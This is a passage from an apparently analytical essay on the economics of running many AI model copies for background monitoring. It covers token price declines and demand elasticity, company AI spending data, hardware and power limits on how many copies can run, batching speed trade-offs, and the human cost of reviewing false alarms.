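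For AI, chips are the equivalent of coal. If a developer halves both the computing power needed for each token and the token's price, total chip use grows only if customers buy more than twice as many tokens. But if the price falls because developers accept a smaller profit, each token still needs the same computing power, so any increase in tokens sold increases chip use. Customers can then run more copies without spending more.

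The shop's elasticity is only 0.5, so any growth in total spending has to come from other users. A hypothetical sports club has a booking page that also breaks once a month, but the club loses only 50 cents for every hour the page is down. A volunteer checks the page once a day, so the club loses about $6 a month. At 20 cents a check, using a copy would cost the club at least $12 a month in checks and lost bookings, so it keeps the volunteer. At 0.2 cents a check, that minimum falls to $1.20, of which 60 cents pays for checks, so the club switches to a copy. The same price drop cuts the shop's spending from $60 to $6 a month, so it would take 90 such clubs per shop to bring total spending back to $60.

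There may well be that many clubs, since most things people look after are small. But to save less than $5 a month, each club has to find the service, set it up and deal with its alerts.

### How fast prices have fallen

Developers rarely cut the price of a model they already sell. More often they release a better one at about the same price, so list prices can barely change while customers get far more for their money. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 list prices and found that the prices of individual models fell by only 7 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu then estimated each model's capability from thousands of test scores and found that the price of a given level of capability fell by about 40 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 10 to 59 per cent. All of that fall came in 2025, mostly in months when new models such as DeepSeek-R1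 and GPT-5 nano went on sale.

Other researchers report much faster price falls. Zhu cites Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI, who found that the price per token of the cheapest model able to reach a given test score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates the cost of running a whole test. Newer models often reason at length before they answer, so a test can cost more even when each token costs less. By this measure, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Zhu also cites Emberson and Roodman, who estimate that the cost of completing a task fell by a factor of about 13 a year.

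| Measure | Period | What $1 of work would cost a year later |
|---|---|---|
| List price of the same model (Zhu) | January 2025 to July 2026 | 93 cents |
| Token at a given capability, all models on sale (Zhu) | January 2025 to July 2026 | 60 cents |
| Test run at a given score, best-value models (Gundlach and colleagues) | April 2024 to November 2025 | 10 to 20 cents |
| Completed task (Emberson and Roodman) | Since 2023 | 8 cents |
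| Token from the cheapest model at a given score (Cottier and colleagues) | Mainly 2023 to early 2025 | 0.1 to 11 cents |

Zhu's main figure is lower partly because it covers every model on sale, including those that are poor value. That can't fully explain the difference, because prices for even the cheapest models above the median capability of January 2025 fell by only 37 per cent a year in Zhu's data. The later period probably matters too, since the steepest price falls came early.

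Zhu couldn't establish that the price of a completed task had fallen. This is weak evidence against Emberson and Roodman, because Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and applied it to every earlier month. Zhu's data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Emberson and Roodman's study.

Someone who always wants the best model may see no saving. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running leading models through the tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that token prices for economy models halve about every 1.1 years, while those for flagship models show almost no steady trend.

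Falling prices should help watching more than searching for ideas. A model that can recognise a suspicious bank charge today will still be good enough next year, and by then a cheaper one can probably do the same job. A search for new ideas may need the best model available. The family's half-hourly watcher cost about $300 a month without a cache, to guard against losing $50. If its price fell as fast as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, it would reach $50 a month within 9 to 13 months. At Zhu's rate, that would take three and a half years.

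### Estimates of the elasticity

On OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, several companies often sell the same open-source model at different prices. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used those differences to estimate how buyers respond to price when model quality stays the same. Their preferred estimate is an elasticity of 1.11, with an uncertainty range of roughly 0.7 to 1.5.

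The elasticity should be lower for the whole market. Some of the business a company gains by cutting its price comes from rivals, and that gain disappears when they all cut prices together. OpenRouter also sends some requests to cheaper sellers automatically, so part of the response to a price cut comes from its software. Demirer and colleagues conclude that a Jevons effect is unlikely in the short run. They leave the long run open because firms may need time to decide what else they could use AI for.

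Two model releases suggest where that growth might come from. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, most of its use came from people who had been using the previous Sonnet. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap, fast model released that month, seemed to add to total use without displacing other models. These are simple before-and-after comparisons, but *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, describes a similar pattern. It calls demand inelastic overall but treats very cheap models as a partial exception, because people used them for far more tasks. Small, cheap models are also the most practical for continuous monitoring, so a Jevons effect is more plausible there than for copies of the best model.

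Customers can also respond to a price cut by switching to a better model. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a given capability fell during 2025, but customers kept moving to better models, so the average price they paid per token stayed roughly constant. A firm that upgrades its watcher in this way improves its checks without running more of them.

### What companies spent in 2026

The most detailed figures on company spending come from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment to more than 70,000 American businesses. Ramp also sells a tool for controlling AI costs, and its customers include many technology firms, so its figures probably overstate what a typical business spends.

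According to Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown*, its customers' average monthly spending on tokens rose 13-fold from January 2025 to January 2026. Ramp's *Three things ‘experts’ got wrong about AI* notes that people in the industry had expected spending to level off as tokens became cheaper. Little of the growth can safely be attributed to a Jevons effect, in which lower prices lead to higher total spending, because the models also improved greatly that year and some companies rewarded employees simply for using them. Mint reports that Meta ranked its staff by token use and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend".

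In April 2026 Uber said it had spent its full-year AI budget in four months. Its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to link the rising spending on Claude to anything customers valued. Uber then capped each employee's token spending at $1,500 a month per coding tool, while Meta and Amazon dropped their rankings.

Most companies had no such problem. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* gives monthly spending of about $7,450 per employee among the top 1 per cent of firms, $611 among the top 10 per cent and $11 at the median firm. An Atlanta Fed survey (2026) supports the median figure, as more than half of the businesses surveyed expected to spend no more than $200 per employee in all of 2026, or about $17 a month.

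By October the median on Ramp had risen to about $16, according to Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). The table compares that month's spending with the cost of the half-hourly watcher used earlier. The watcher costs about $40 a month on Opus 5.5 with a one-hour cache and $7.56 on Haiku 5.5 without one.

| Firms on Ramp | AI spending per employee in October | Opus watchers the money would buy | Haiku watchers the money would buy |
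|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 per cent | $10,200 | 250 | 1,350 |
| Top 10 per cent | $801 | 20 | 106 |
| Median | $16.32 | Less than one | 2 |

The heaviest spenders could therefore afford hundreds of watchers for each employee, if they thought watching was worth more than what they buy now. The median firm would have to more than double its AI spending to run one Opus watcher per employee. Ramp estimates that 1 per cent of businesses account for 80 per cent of business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, so the number of copies running depends heavily on what a few firms choose.

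Growth in token spending slowed abruptly in late summer. UA.News' *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September* reports that token spending on Ramp jumped by 42 per cent in July, but that in August and September customers used more tokens and spent little more. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* attributes this mainly to lower prices for the leading models. The average price Ramp's customers paid for a million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 by 9 September, according to Inc. Russia, and by another 21 per cent in October.

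AI spending rose by only 1.65 per cent in October. If both October figures cover the same purchases, token use grew by about 29 per cent. That would imply an elasticity barely above 1 if the price cut caused all of the growth, but more firms were buying AI anyway, so the immediate response to the price was probably weaker.

Ramp's co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, said in November that the "Jevons paradox broke". Freedom Bunker's *It's Very Clear In The Data* (2026) quotes him explaining that many jobs, perhaps including accounting, don't need a model smarter than the ones businesses already have. He added that the change might be temporary. A few months are too short to rule out a long-run effect, especially since firms need time to build new uses around a lower price. The slowdown is also worse for developers' revenue than for background work. If Ramp is right that competition is driving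 prices down, some of the cuts reduced developers' profits, and customers were using more computing power without paying much more.

The new spending went largely to work that someone was waiting for. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72 per cent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer service's share rose from 0.8 per cent in June to 13.3 per cent in October, which Ramp thinks may reflect the use of chatbots.

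AI itself could create more for firms to monitor. In IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills*, Eric Syphard of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton said that several of his customers had spent more on agents that observe other agents than on the original application. If that became common, every new agent would give firms something else to monitor. His examples are anecdotes, though, and he gave them as a warning about cost.

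### Budgets, caps and the case against them

Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, told IT Brew that staff may not use the most capable models for certain tasks that "run overnight on a loop", such as preparing a daily news briefing. They can still run these tasks with a cheaper model. At the prices used earlier for an overnight report, a briefing costs about $1 with Opus 5.5 and 2.5 cents with Haiku 5.5. A daily briefing for each of 1,000 employees would cost about $365,000 a year with Opus 5.5 and about $9,000 with Haiku 5.5.

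Such a rule makes sense because nobody has to decide each night whether the briefing is worth another dollar. An employee sets it up once and perhaps stops reading it after a month, but the company keeps paying. A programmer who waits for an answer notices whether it was useful.

Other companies limit the total instead. Chris Talevi, the head of information security at the software company Domino Data Lab, divided its annual AI budget into monthly allowances for each employee, based on how much value he expected that person to add. Employees who need more can approve it themselves. Uber's cap of $1,500 would pay for about 37 Opus watchers that check every half hour with the one-hour cache, or five without it. But an employee would have to take that money from their own AI budget for coding, so the cap creates an opportunity cost even when the AI developer has plenty of chip capacity to sell.

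*Our AI agent experience* (Cohen and Mohen, 2026) argues that companies should stop rationing tokens and instead compare what a finished piece of work costs with and without AI. One of the two executives' companies had been quoted $60,000 for a website. Three employees who had never built one did it in three days with agents, using a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens. A cap that blocked that spending would have cost the company far more than it saved.

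Their other main example is closer to background work. They asked an AI to reformat the slides for a board presentation about a company they wanted to buy. It also checked the facts, found several material errors and, unasked, advised them to cut their offer by 40 per cent. They reviewed its reasoning and lowered the bid. The advice may have been worth far more than the formatting.

The two men chose both examples from successes in their own businesses, and neither says how often an agent spent money without producing anything useful. In the acquisition case, someone was also reading the result to make a decision. That case shows that unrequested checks can be valuable during a job people care about, which is different from checking everything all the time.

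Cohen's test works well for a website, because the company can compare the finished product with the quote. It is harder to apply to a watcher, because a rare danger might not appear in a given year. Glyman favors something between a cap and unlimited use. He calls flat token budgets "a bit of a silly way of doing things" and would gladly give more to an employee who turns $1,000 into $10,000, but not to one who spends $1,000 preparing for the week with no result. Under that rule, a company would fund background work only when someone could show what it achieved.

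### How much of the use is unattended

Most of these figures give little direct evidence about background work. According to TechInformed, Ramp's measure of AI spending includes subscriptions, coding agents, tokens and rented chips. It therefore combines spending on a copy that reads server logs all night with spending on a code change that a programmer requests and waits ten minutes for.

*First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) describes an indirect test by Ramp's economists of whether unattended work is growing as a share of AI use. They compared token use on each day of the week with ordinary card spending. Most people take Sunday off, but a copy that checks something every half hour runs all week. If unattended work were a growing share of the total, Sunday's share of weekly token use should have risen. Instead, it fell from 9.8 per cent in the last quarter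 of 2025 to 6.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's 6.5 per cent share of card transactions. Ramp concludes that people still direct and supervise most AI use.

This is the best available evidence, but it leaves a wide range for the share of tokens used by continuous work. Work spread evenly over the week would use one seventh of its tokens, or 14.3 per cent, on Sunday. If continuous work had accounted for all Sunday use, which was 6.3 per cent of the weekly total, it would have made up 44 per cent of all tokens (6.3 divided by 14.3). The true share must be lower, since some people do use AI themselves on Sundays, and it could be close to zero. A fall in Sunday's share also doesn't prove that continuous work shrank. If total weekly use grew by more than 56 per cent between the two quarters, Sunday use grew as well.

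The comparison is also likely to miss work triggered by events. If a script calls a model whenever a customer places an order or a programmer changes some code, most of the calls will come on working days, even though nobody is waiting for the results.

Ramp itself may be an example. ZenML, a software company, reports that automations now start more sessions of Ramp's in-house coding agent, Inspect, than people do. Some automations run on a schedule and others respond to events in other systems. ZenML counts sessions, not tokens, so one long task that an engineer requested may use as much computing power as hundreds of brief automatic ones. If most of the automatic sessions respond to changes that people make during the week, Ramp could run many of them without using many more tokens on a Sunday.

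## How many copies the hardware can run, and how fast

Even a firm with an unlimited budget can run copies only on chips that exist and have electricity. In October 2025, Epoch AI roughly estimated how much human work OpenAI's chips could do. It started from the 19 trillion tokens a day mentioned earlier, which it had worked out in two ways.

### From chips to working days

The first method started with the hardware. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI had AI chips equivalent to about 1.1 million Nvidia H100s. About 44 per cent of this capacity, or 480,000 H100-equivalents, was running models, and the rest was used for training and experiments. Epoch AI assumed that chips running models reach only 5 to 30 per cent of their top speed, which left about 10²⁵ calculations a day. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, probably needed 100 to 600 billion calculations per token. Dividing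 the daily calculations by the calculations per token gives 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

The second estimate started from the number of messages ChatGPT was sending, about 4 billion a day. If an average message takes 4,000 tokens and developers' programs add a quarter to the total, GPT-5 produces 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combined the two estimates, with their uncertainties, and got a median of 19 trillion.

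The number of tokens that make up a person's working day is harder to estimate. Epoch AI tried two measures. One is the speed at which people think, about 380 words a minute. The other comes from METR, which tests AI agents on software tasks and records how long people take to do the same tasks. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour.

| Measure of a working day | Tokens in eight hours | Workers that 19 trillion tokens would supply |
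|---|---|---|
| A person's thinking speed | 240,000 | 80 million |
| GPT-5's use of tokens on timed tasks | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 million to 24 million |

The thinking-speed measure treats a token from GPT-5 as equal to a token of human thought. This sometimes understates how much the model does per token, since it can translate a text using far fewer tokens than a person would need to think through the translation. On the METR tasks, the measure overstates it. Epoch AI gave weight to both possibilities and estimated a median of 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

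The top of that range is 750 times the bottom, so the estimate is useful mainly for its order of magnitude. It also applies only to tasks that GPT-5 could do. Seven million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but the world's workforce is hundreds of times larger than seven million.

Some earlier estimates divided the available computing power by that of a human brain, which researchers often put at 10¹⁵ calculations a second. By that method, OpenAI's 10²⁵ calculations a day, or about 1.2 × 10²⁰ a second, equal the computing power of only about 100,000 brains. Epoch AI describes its own estimate of 7 million as around 500 times larger, but it is about 70 times larger.

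Part of the gap comes from working hours. The brain calculation runs each brain for 24 hours a day, while Epoch AI's workers do eight-hour days, so 100,000 brains would cover 300,000 working days every 24 hours. Most of the rest is because GPT-5 seems to need much less computation than a brain for the tasks it can do. The brain figure is also very uncertain. If a brain does only a tenth as many calculations as assumed, the same chips could run ten times as many brains. For today's models, counting the tokens they actually use makes more sense.

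### Copies that never stop

A copy that works at a person's pace around the clock needs three times as many tokens as one that works eight hours a day. At 100,000 to 1 million tokens an hour, it uses 2.4 to 24 million a day. OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day would therefore support about 0.8 to 8 million such copies if ChatGPT were used for nothing else. At the $10 per million output tokens that OpenAI charged for GPT-5, each copy would cost $24 to $240 a day.

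These are units of human work, and one running copy may do more or less than one unit. At 50 tokens a second, a copy writes 180,000 tokens an hour. It would finish a task that takes a person an hour in about 33 minutes if the task needs 100,000 tokens, or in about five and a half hours if it needs a million.

Watching uses far fewer tokens than this. The half-hourly watcher described earlier costs $10.08 a day on Opus 5.5 without a cache, as much as 504,000 output tokens. With a one-hour cache, it costs as much as 67,500. If prices roughly reflect the chip time that reading and writing take, OpenAI's chips could have run about 38 million of these watchers without a cache, or 280 million with one.

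### What has changed since the estimate

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's stock at 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. About half of the company's computing in 2025 went to running models. That share of the stock would be about 870,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.8 times the figure in the October estimate. Part of this three-month increase comes from a change in method, because Epoch AI based the new estimate on OpenAI's reported electricity use and the old one on press reports about its computing.

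If token output grew in proportion, OpenAI could have produced about 34 trillion tokens a day by the end of the year. The table shows what that output would support if all of it went to a single kind of work.

| What each copy does all day | Output tokens a day, or the same value | Copies in October 2025 | Copies at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's work at 1 million tokens an hour | 24 million | 0.8 million | 1.4 million |
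| Writes at 50 tokens a second | 4.3 million | 4.4 million | 8 million |
| A person's work at 100,000 tokens an hour | 2.4 million | 8 million | 14 million |
| Checks every half hour, no cache | 504,000 | 38 million | 68 million |
| Checks every half hour, one-hour cache | 67,500 | 280 million | 510 million |

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind had 1.58 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 615,000. Adding OpenAI brings the total to about 6.1 million. If all five used half of their chips to run models, they could support roughly 5 to 50 million copies doing a person's work around the clock. Half is probably too high for some of them, though. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent less than a third of its computing budget on serving customers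 in the first half of 2026.

Token counts have also risen. In July 2025 Google reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens a month across its AI models, or just over 30 trillion a day. Rijo reported that its traffic from developers' programs alone has since reached about 46 trillion a day. Google's counts may include input text as well as the text its models generate, so they can't be compared directly with the estimate for OpenAI.

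Newer models could need more computation per token, which would reduce the number of copies the same chips can run. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, five times its price for GPT-5. If each token also takes five times as much computation, the chips that could produce 34 trillion GPT-5 tokens a day would produce about 7 trillion from Astra. The higher price may instead reflect a larger profit, and Astra may need fewer tokens for the same task. Still, a developer that uses its best model for every task will run fewer copies than an estimate based only on its number of chips would predict.

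Customers already want more compute than developers can supply. In a May 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Anthropic told investors in its filing that "customer demand exceeds available compute". Ramp's autumn figures suggest that the shortage may since have eased, because businesses' spending on tokens was levelling off, although Ramp's customers were still using more tokens each month.

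### Forecasts of millions and a count of 30,000

People began estimating how many copies of a model developers could run well before AI agents existed. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated that the chips OpenAI used to train GPT-4 did about 3 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second and that GPT-4 needed about 10¹² calculations for each token. They could therefore generate 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies running at ten tokens a second each. He expected the number of copies to rise to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6.

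Davidson's forecast for GPT-5 was too low. At the ten tokens a second he assumed for each copy, OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day would be enough for 22 million copies running continuously. He counted only the chips used for training, and he assumed that each new model would need ten times as much computation per token as the last. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needs less computation per token than he assumed for GPT-4.

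Later forecasts were for faster copies as well as more of them. In 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, imagined millions of copies of a future model working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, made a similar forecast for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. In it, the leading developer would use 6 per cent of its computing power to run about a million copies by the end of 2027, each at 50 times the speed of human thought. His detailed table gives lower figures of 600,000 copies and 430 tokens a second for each. Together these copies would write about 22 trillion tokens a day, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for the whole of OpenAI in October 2025.

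Dean's forecasts for chips have held up well so far. He expected the leading developer to have an average of 1 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI rise from 386,000 at the start of that year to 1.74 million at the end. He expected the developer to spend $30 billion on computing in 2026, while OpenAI has committed about $50 billion. His forecasts for the copies are more speculative, because they depend on AI becoming able to do most of the research. Even then, he kept the copies' share of the chips at 6 per cent, because more AI researchers would be of little use without chips for their experiments.

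The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports an actual count to compare with these forecasts: about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. That is about three agents for every person working at all the leading AI developers in 2025, when Epoch AI put their combined staff at around 10,000. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion of the agents' decisions that month, which works out at about one per agent every 80 seconds.

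The agents probably use only a small part of Anthropic's computing. If all 30,000 wrote nonstop at 50 tokens a second, they would produce 130 billion tokens a day, worth $5.2 million at the list price of Fable 5.2. But Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve customers, so producing those tokens might cost it about $800,000. The same article puts the company's spending on training, research and internal use at $5.9 billion or more for the first half of 2026, or about $33 million a day. The agents' writing would take a little over 2 per cent of that, and their reading and the experiments they start would add to it.

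Ten times as many agents would take about a quarter of the same budget, a large share for a company short of chips. The hardware could therefore run far more than 30,000 agents, but it could run the millions in the forecasts only if Anthropic gave up much of its other research. Dean's figure for early 2027 is 300,000 copies, each generating 230 tokens a second.

The count covers one platform and comes from Anthropic. People assign tasks to most of these agents or supervise them, and Anthropic says Claude does not work fully autonomously in any of the research it measured. The figure is therefore better evidence that a company can run tens of thousands of copies at once than that it would use them for monitoring that nobody requested.

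### Why a fast copy costs more

A developer can use the same chips to run many slow copies or a few fast ones. To write a single token, a chip has to read the model's weights from its memory. Having read them once, it can write the next token for many copies at the same time, and engineers call the copies that a chip serves together a batch. For each copy, the chip also has to read the intermediate results from the text so far, which are the same results that prompt caching stores. The speed of each copy is therefore roughly:

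tokens per second = memory speed ÷ (size of the weights + copies × memory per copy)

Dean applies this to a chip that he expects a leading developer to design by 2027. It can read 720 terabytes a second from its memory. The model's weights take 5 terabytes, and each copy needs another 25 gigabytes for a context of 20,000 tokens. With some memory set aside for other purposes, the chip has room for 440 copies. The speed for 440 copies is Dean's own figure, and the rest of the table follows from the formula.

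| Copies on one chip | Tokens a second for each copy | Tokens a second in total | Cost per token compared with 440 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 143 | 143 | 138 times |
| 10 | 137 | 1,370 | 14 times |
| 100 | 96 | 9,600 | 2 times |
| 440 | 45 | 19,800 | the same |

Ten copies sharing a chip each run almost as fast as one copy alone, because reading the model's weights takes most of the time and the chip can read them once for the whole batch. A developer that served each customer separately would waste nearly all of its chips' computing capacity. Beyond about 100 copies, enlarging the batch improves efficiency much less and noticeably slows each copy.

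To make a copy faster than this, the developer has to spread the model over several chips, so that each chip reads only part of the weights. In Dean's example, ten chips together run ten copies, and each copy writes 1,350 tokens a second. With 1,000 chips, a developer could run either 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The fast copies are 30 times as quick, but together they write only about a fifteenth as many tokens, so each token costs about 15 times as much.

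The true difference is probably smaller, because Dean's example counts only the time spent reading from memory. At 440 copies, the chip would also have to do about 4 × 10¹⁷ calculations a second, four times the limit he assumes at ordinary precision. Using less precise numbers could make the chip fast enough, but only if it ran close to its theoretical limit, and Epoch AI assumes that real chips run far below it. The slow arrangement would therefore serve fewer than 440,000 copies. Dean's example is also optimistic about the fast arrangement, because it assumes that the ten chips lose no time exchanging data.

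Longer contexts also reduce the number of copies that fit in a chip's memory. A chip that can hold 440 copies at 20,000 tokens each can hold only 176 if each needs 50,000 tokens, as the half-hourly watcher does. If the operator cuts the watcher's context to 5,000 tokens, 1,760 copies fit. A watcher doesn't have to occupy the chip between checks, but then the developer must either keep its intermediate results in cheaper storage or compute them again.

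### Which background tasks need speed

Most background tasks suit chips that run many copies at once, each slowly. The table shows how long a copy would take to write its output at each of Dean's two speeds, excluding reading time. The fourth row covers ProAct, the system that prepares between a user's messages. It divides the tokens ProAct used in each conversation by the roughly seven pauses it had to work in.

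| Task | Tokens to write | At 45 tokens a second | At 1,350 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short check | 500 | 11 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| A check with long reasoning | 5,000 | 2 minutes | 4 seconds |
| An overnight report | 10,000 | 4 minutes | 7 seconds |
| Preparing between two messages | 16,000 | 6 minutes | 12 seconds |
| A long proof or program | 10 million | 2.6 days | 2 hours |

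A faster copy would barely help the family with the bank watcher. If the copy checks every half hour, an average of 15 minutes passes before it looks at a wrongful charge, and a faster reply saves only 11 seconds. An operator who wants to hear sooner would gain more by paying for more frequent checks. Speed matters just as little for other work that can wait, such as the overnight report, the landlord's letters and Gwern's search for ideas.

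Speed matters more when there is little time to act. If a thief needs ten minutes to empty an account, a slow copy working for the firm trying to stop the theft could take two of those minutes to reason about what it has found. A trader has even less time, because rivals may be reading the same news. An assistant that prepares between messages also has a deadline, since few people wait six minutes before typing again. Slow copies could meet that deadline if the preparation were split into separate searches that ran at the same time, but not if each search depended on the one before.

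A fast copy saves the most time on long jobs, because the steps of a job like writing a proof must be done in order and can't be split among extra copies. The time saved may not be worth the higher price. A mathematician might happily wait two and a half days for an answer to a problem that has been open for decades if the slower copy costs a fifteenth as much. Dean expects developers to favour speed more from 2028, as extra copies start to add less to their research.

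Generating text faster saves less time when an agent spends most of its time waiting for other programs. In Anthropic's example of an hour-long coding session, the agent spent about five minutes writing, at 50 tokens a second. A copy that wrote 27 times faster would still take about 55 minutes to finish. Speeding up the tests it was waiting for would help more.

### Chips and power

How many more copies developers can run next year depends largely on chips they have already ordered. Anthropic's filing links its recent growth to capacity bought 12 to 18 months ahead. Tom's Hardware calculates that the company has since signed up for roughly $800 billion of further capacity, and that its five largest contracts would cost about $103 billion a year once delivered. Dylan Patel estimates that capacity costs $10 million to $15 million a megawatt, so $103 billion would pay for 7 to 10 gigawatts,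 about four to five times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Anthropic would need to more than double its revenue to afford these contracts.

Chip factories limit how quickly such orders can be filled. In 2025 Dean expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents that March to 100 million at the end of 2027. He thought the main constraints were the supply of fast memory and advanced packaging, the step in which manufacturers join memory to processors. He expected the capacity to make the chips themselves to become a problem only after 2027. Memory now accounts for nearly two-thirds of the cost of AI chip components, according to Epoch AI, which fits his view that it is in short supply. Memory also determines how many copies fit on a chip.

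A single developer's computing power can grow faster than the world's stock of chips if the developer rents a larger share of that stock. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. That can't continue for long, because a company that quadruples its chips every year while the world's stock grows 2.25-fold would go from a tenth of the total to all of it in four years.

Electricity use makes the limit more concrete. OpenAI used about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for 1.5 million American homes. If half of that power ran models, a copy doing a person's work around the clock would have needed 66 to 660 watts, depending on how many tokens the work took. At that rate, a billion copies would draw 66 to 660 gigawatts. Dean expects the world's AI data centres to use about 60 gigawatts at the end of 2027, and the United States to have 1,350 gigawatts of generating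 capacity. Running billions of capable copies nonstop is therefore not feasible for now, unless each comes to need far less computation.

Running a watcher for every adult in the United States is feasible. By the same calculation, a watcher that checks every half hour needs about 14 watts without a cache and 2 watts with one. For roughly 260 million adults, that comes to 3.6 gigawatts without a cache, nearly twice OpenAI's total at the end of 2025, or half a gigawatt with one.

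## Who checks what the copies produce

Suppose a company runs about 21,000 copies that each make a check every half hour, for a total of about a million checks a day. Ten of those checks involve a real problem, and the copies catch all ten, but they also wrongly flag one in every thousand harmless cases. The company therefore gets about 1,000 false alarms a day, and only about 1 per cent of its alerts are real. If a person needs ten minutes to investigate each alert, the company needs 168 hours of work a day, or 21 full-time staff, rising to about 30 if it covers weekends too.

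The share of alerts that are real is:

real alerts ÷ (real alerts + harmless checks × false alarm rate)

The table shows how the result changes with the false alarm rate, assuming staff cost $30 an hour.

| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alerts that are real | People needed each day | Staff cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 209 | $50,050 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% | 21 | $5,050 |
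| 0.01% | 100 | 9% | 2.3 | $550 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% | 0.4 | $100 |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 91% | 0.2 | $55 |

Real problems occur in one of every 100,000 cases here, so half of the alerts are real only if the false alarm rate is equally low. A watcher that correctly dismisses 99.9 per cent of harmless cases has a false alarm rate 100 times too high.

The same false alarm rate would hardly trouble the family with the bank watcher. At 48 checks a day, they would get a false alarm about every three weeks, and roughly 40 per cent of their alerts would be real. If every adult in the United States had such a watcher, the copies would raise 12.5 million false alarms a day, but each person would deal only with their own. False alarms are a much bigger problem for a company that sends all its alerts to a few employees.

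When tokens are cheaper, the employees who read the alerts account for a larger share of the cost. With a 5,000-token context, a million checks cost about $30,000 on Opus 5.5 and $750 on Haiku 5.5. The employees cost about $5,000 in either case.

The company can reduce alerts by merging repeats, since a copy that flags a harmless payment at noon will probably flag it again at 12:30. It can also tell the copies to flag only stronger evidence, but they will then miss more real problems. If this stricter standard cut false alarms by 90% and made the copies miss two of the ten real problems, the company would save about $4,500 a day in staff time. The change would save money overall only if each missed problem cost less than about $2,250.

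### When checking costs more than producing

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon argued in 1971 that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so attention becomes scarce when information is plentiful. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply a similar argument to work done by AI. In their model, more computing power and knowledge keep lowering the cost of producing a result, while the cost of verifying it depends on people:

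cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the truth is known ÷ expert's experience

Experts check work faster as they gain experience, but if their wages rise more quickly than their speed, the most experienced experts cost the most per check. A firm can safely give a task to AI when the AI costs less than a worker and checking its work costs less than the firm is willing to pay. When the AI is cheaper than a worker but checking costs too much, Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to use the AI anyway and leave its work unchecked, especially if someone else would suffer the consequences of a mistake.

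The second condition can determine whether the company should read its alerts. Investigating an alert costs $5 in staff time. If catching a real problem is worth $1,000 and 1 per cent of alerts are real, the average alert is worth $10, so the company should read them. With a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, only 0.1 per cent of alerts are real and the average alert is worth $1, so the company should ignore them and has no reason to pay for the checks.

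The paper's formula multiplies the expert's wage by the whole time until the truth is known, because it includes the period in which the expert remains responsible for a hidden mistake. That suits a three-year business plan. It exaggerates the cost of checking the bakery's forecast, because the till shows the next evening how many loaves were sold, and a simple program can compare that number with the forecast. The paper's model is theoretical, so it can't establish how much work firms will leave unchecked.

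Work prepared in advance creates less of a backlog than watching does. The landlord has to check a draft only if the letter it answers arrives, so unused drafts take up nobody's time. Gwern's search for ideas needs more human review. If his critic wrongly approves one pair of texts in 1,000, a search through 50 million pairs would leave 50,000 bad ideas for someone to reject. At ten minutes each, that would take about 8,300 hours and cost $250,000. The search itself would cost $1.9 million on Opus 5.5 but only $47,500 on Haiku 5.5, about a fifth of the cost of the review.

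Catalini and colleagues also fear a future shortage of people who can do this checking. Experts learn to recognise mistakes by doing junior work, and firms are automating that work first.

### What happened to code review

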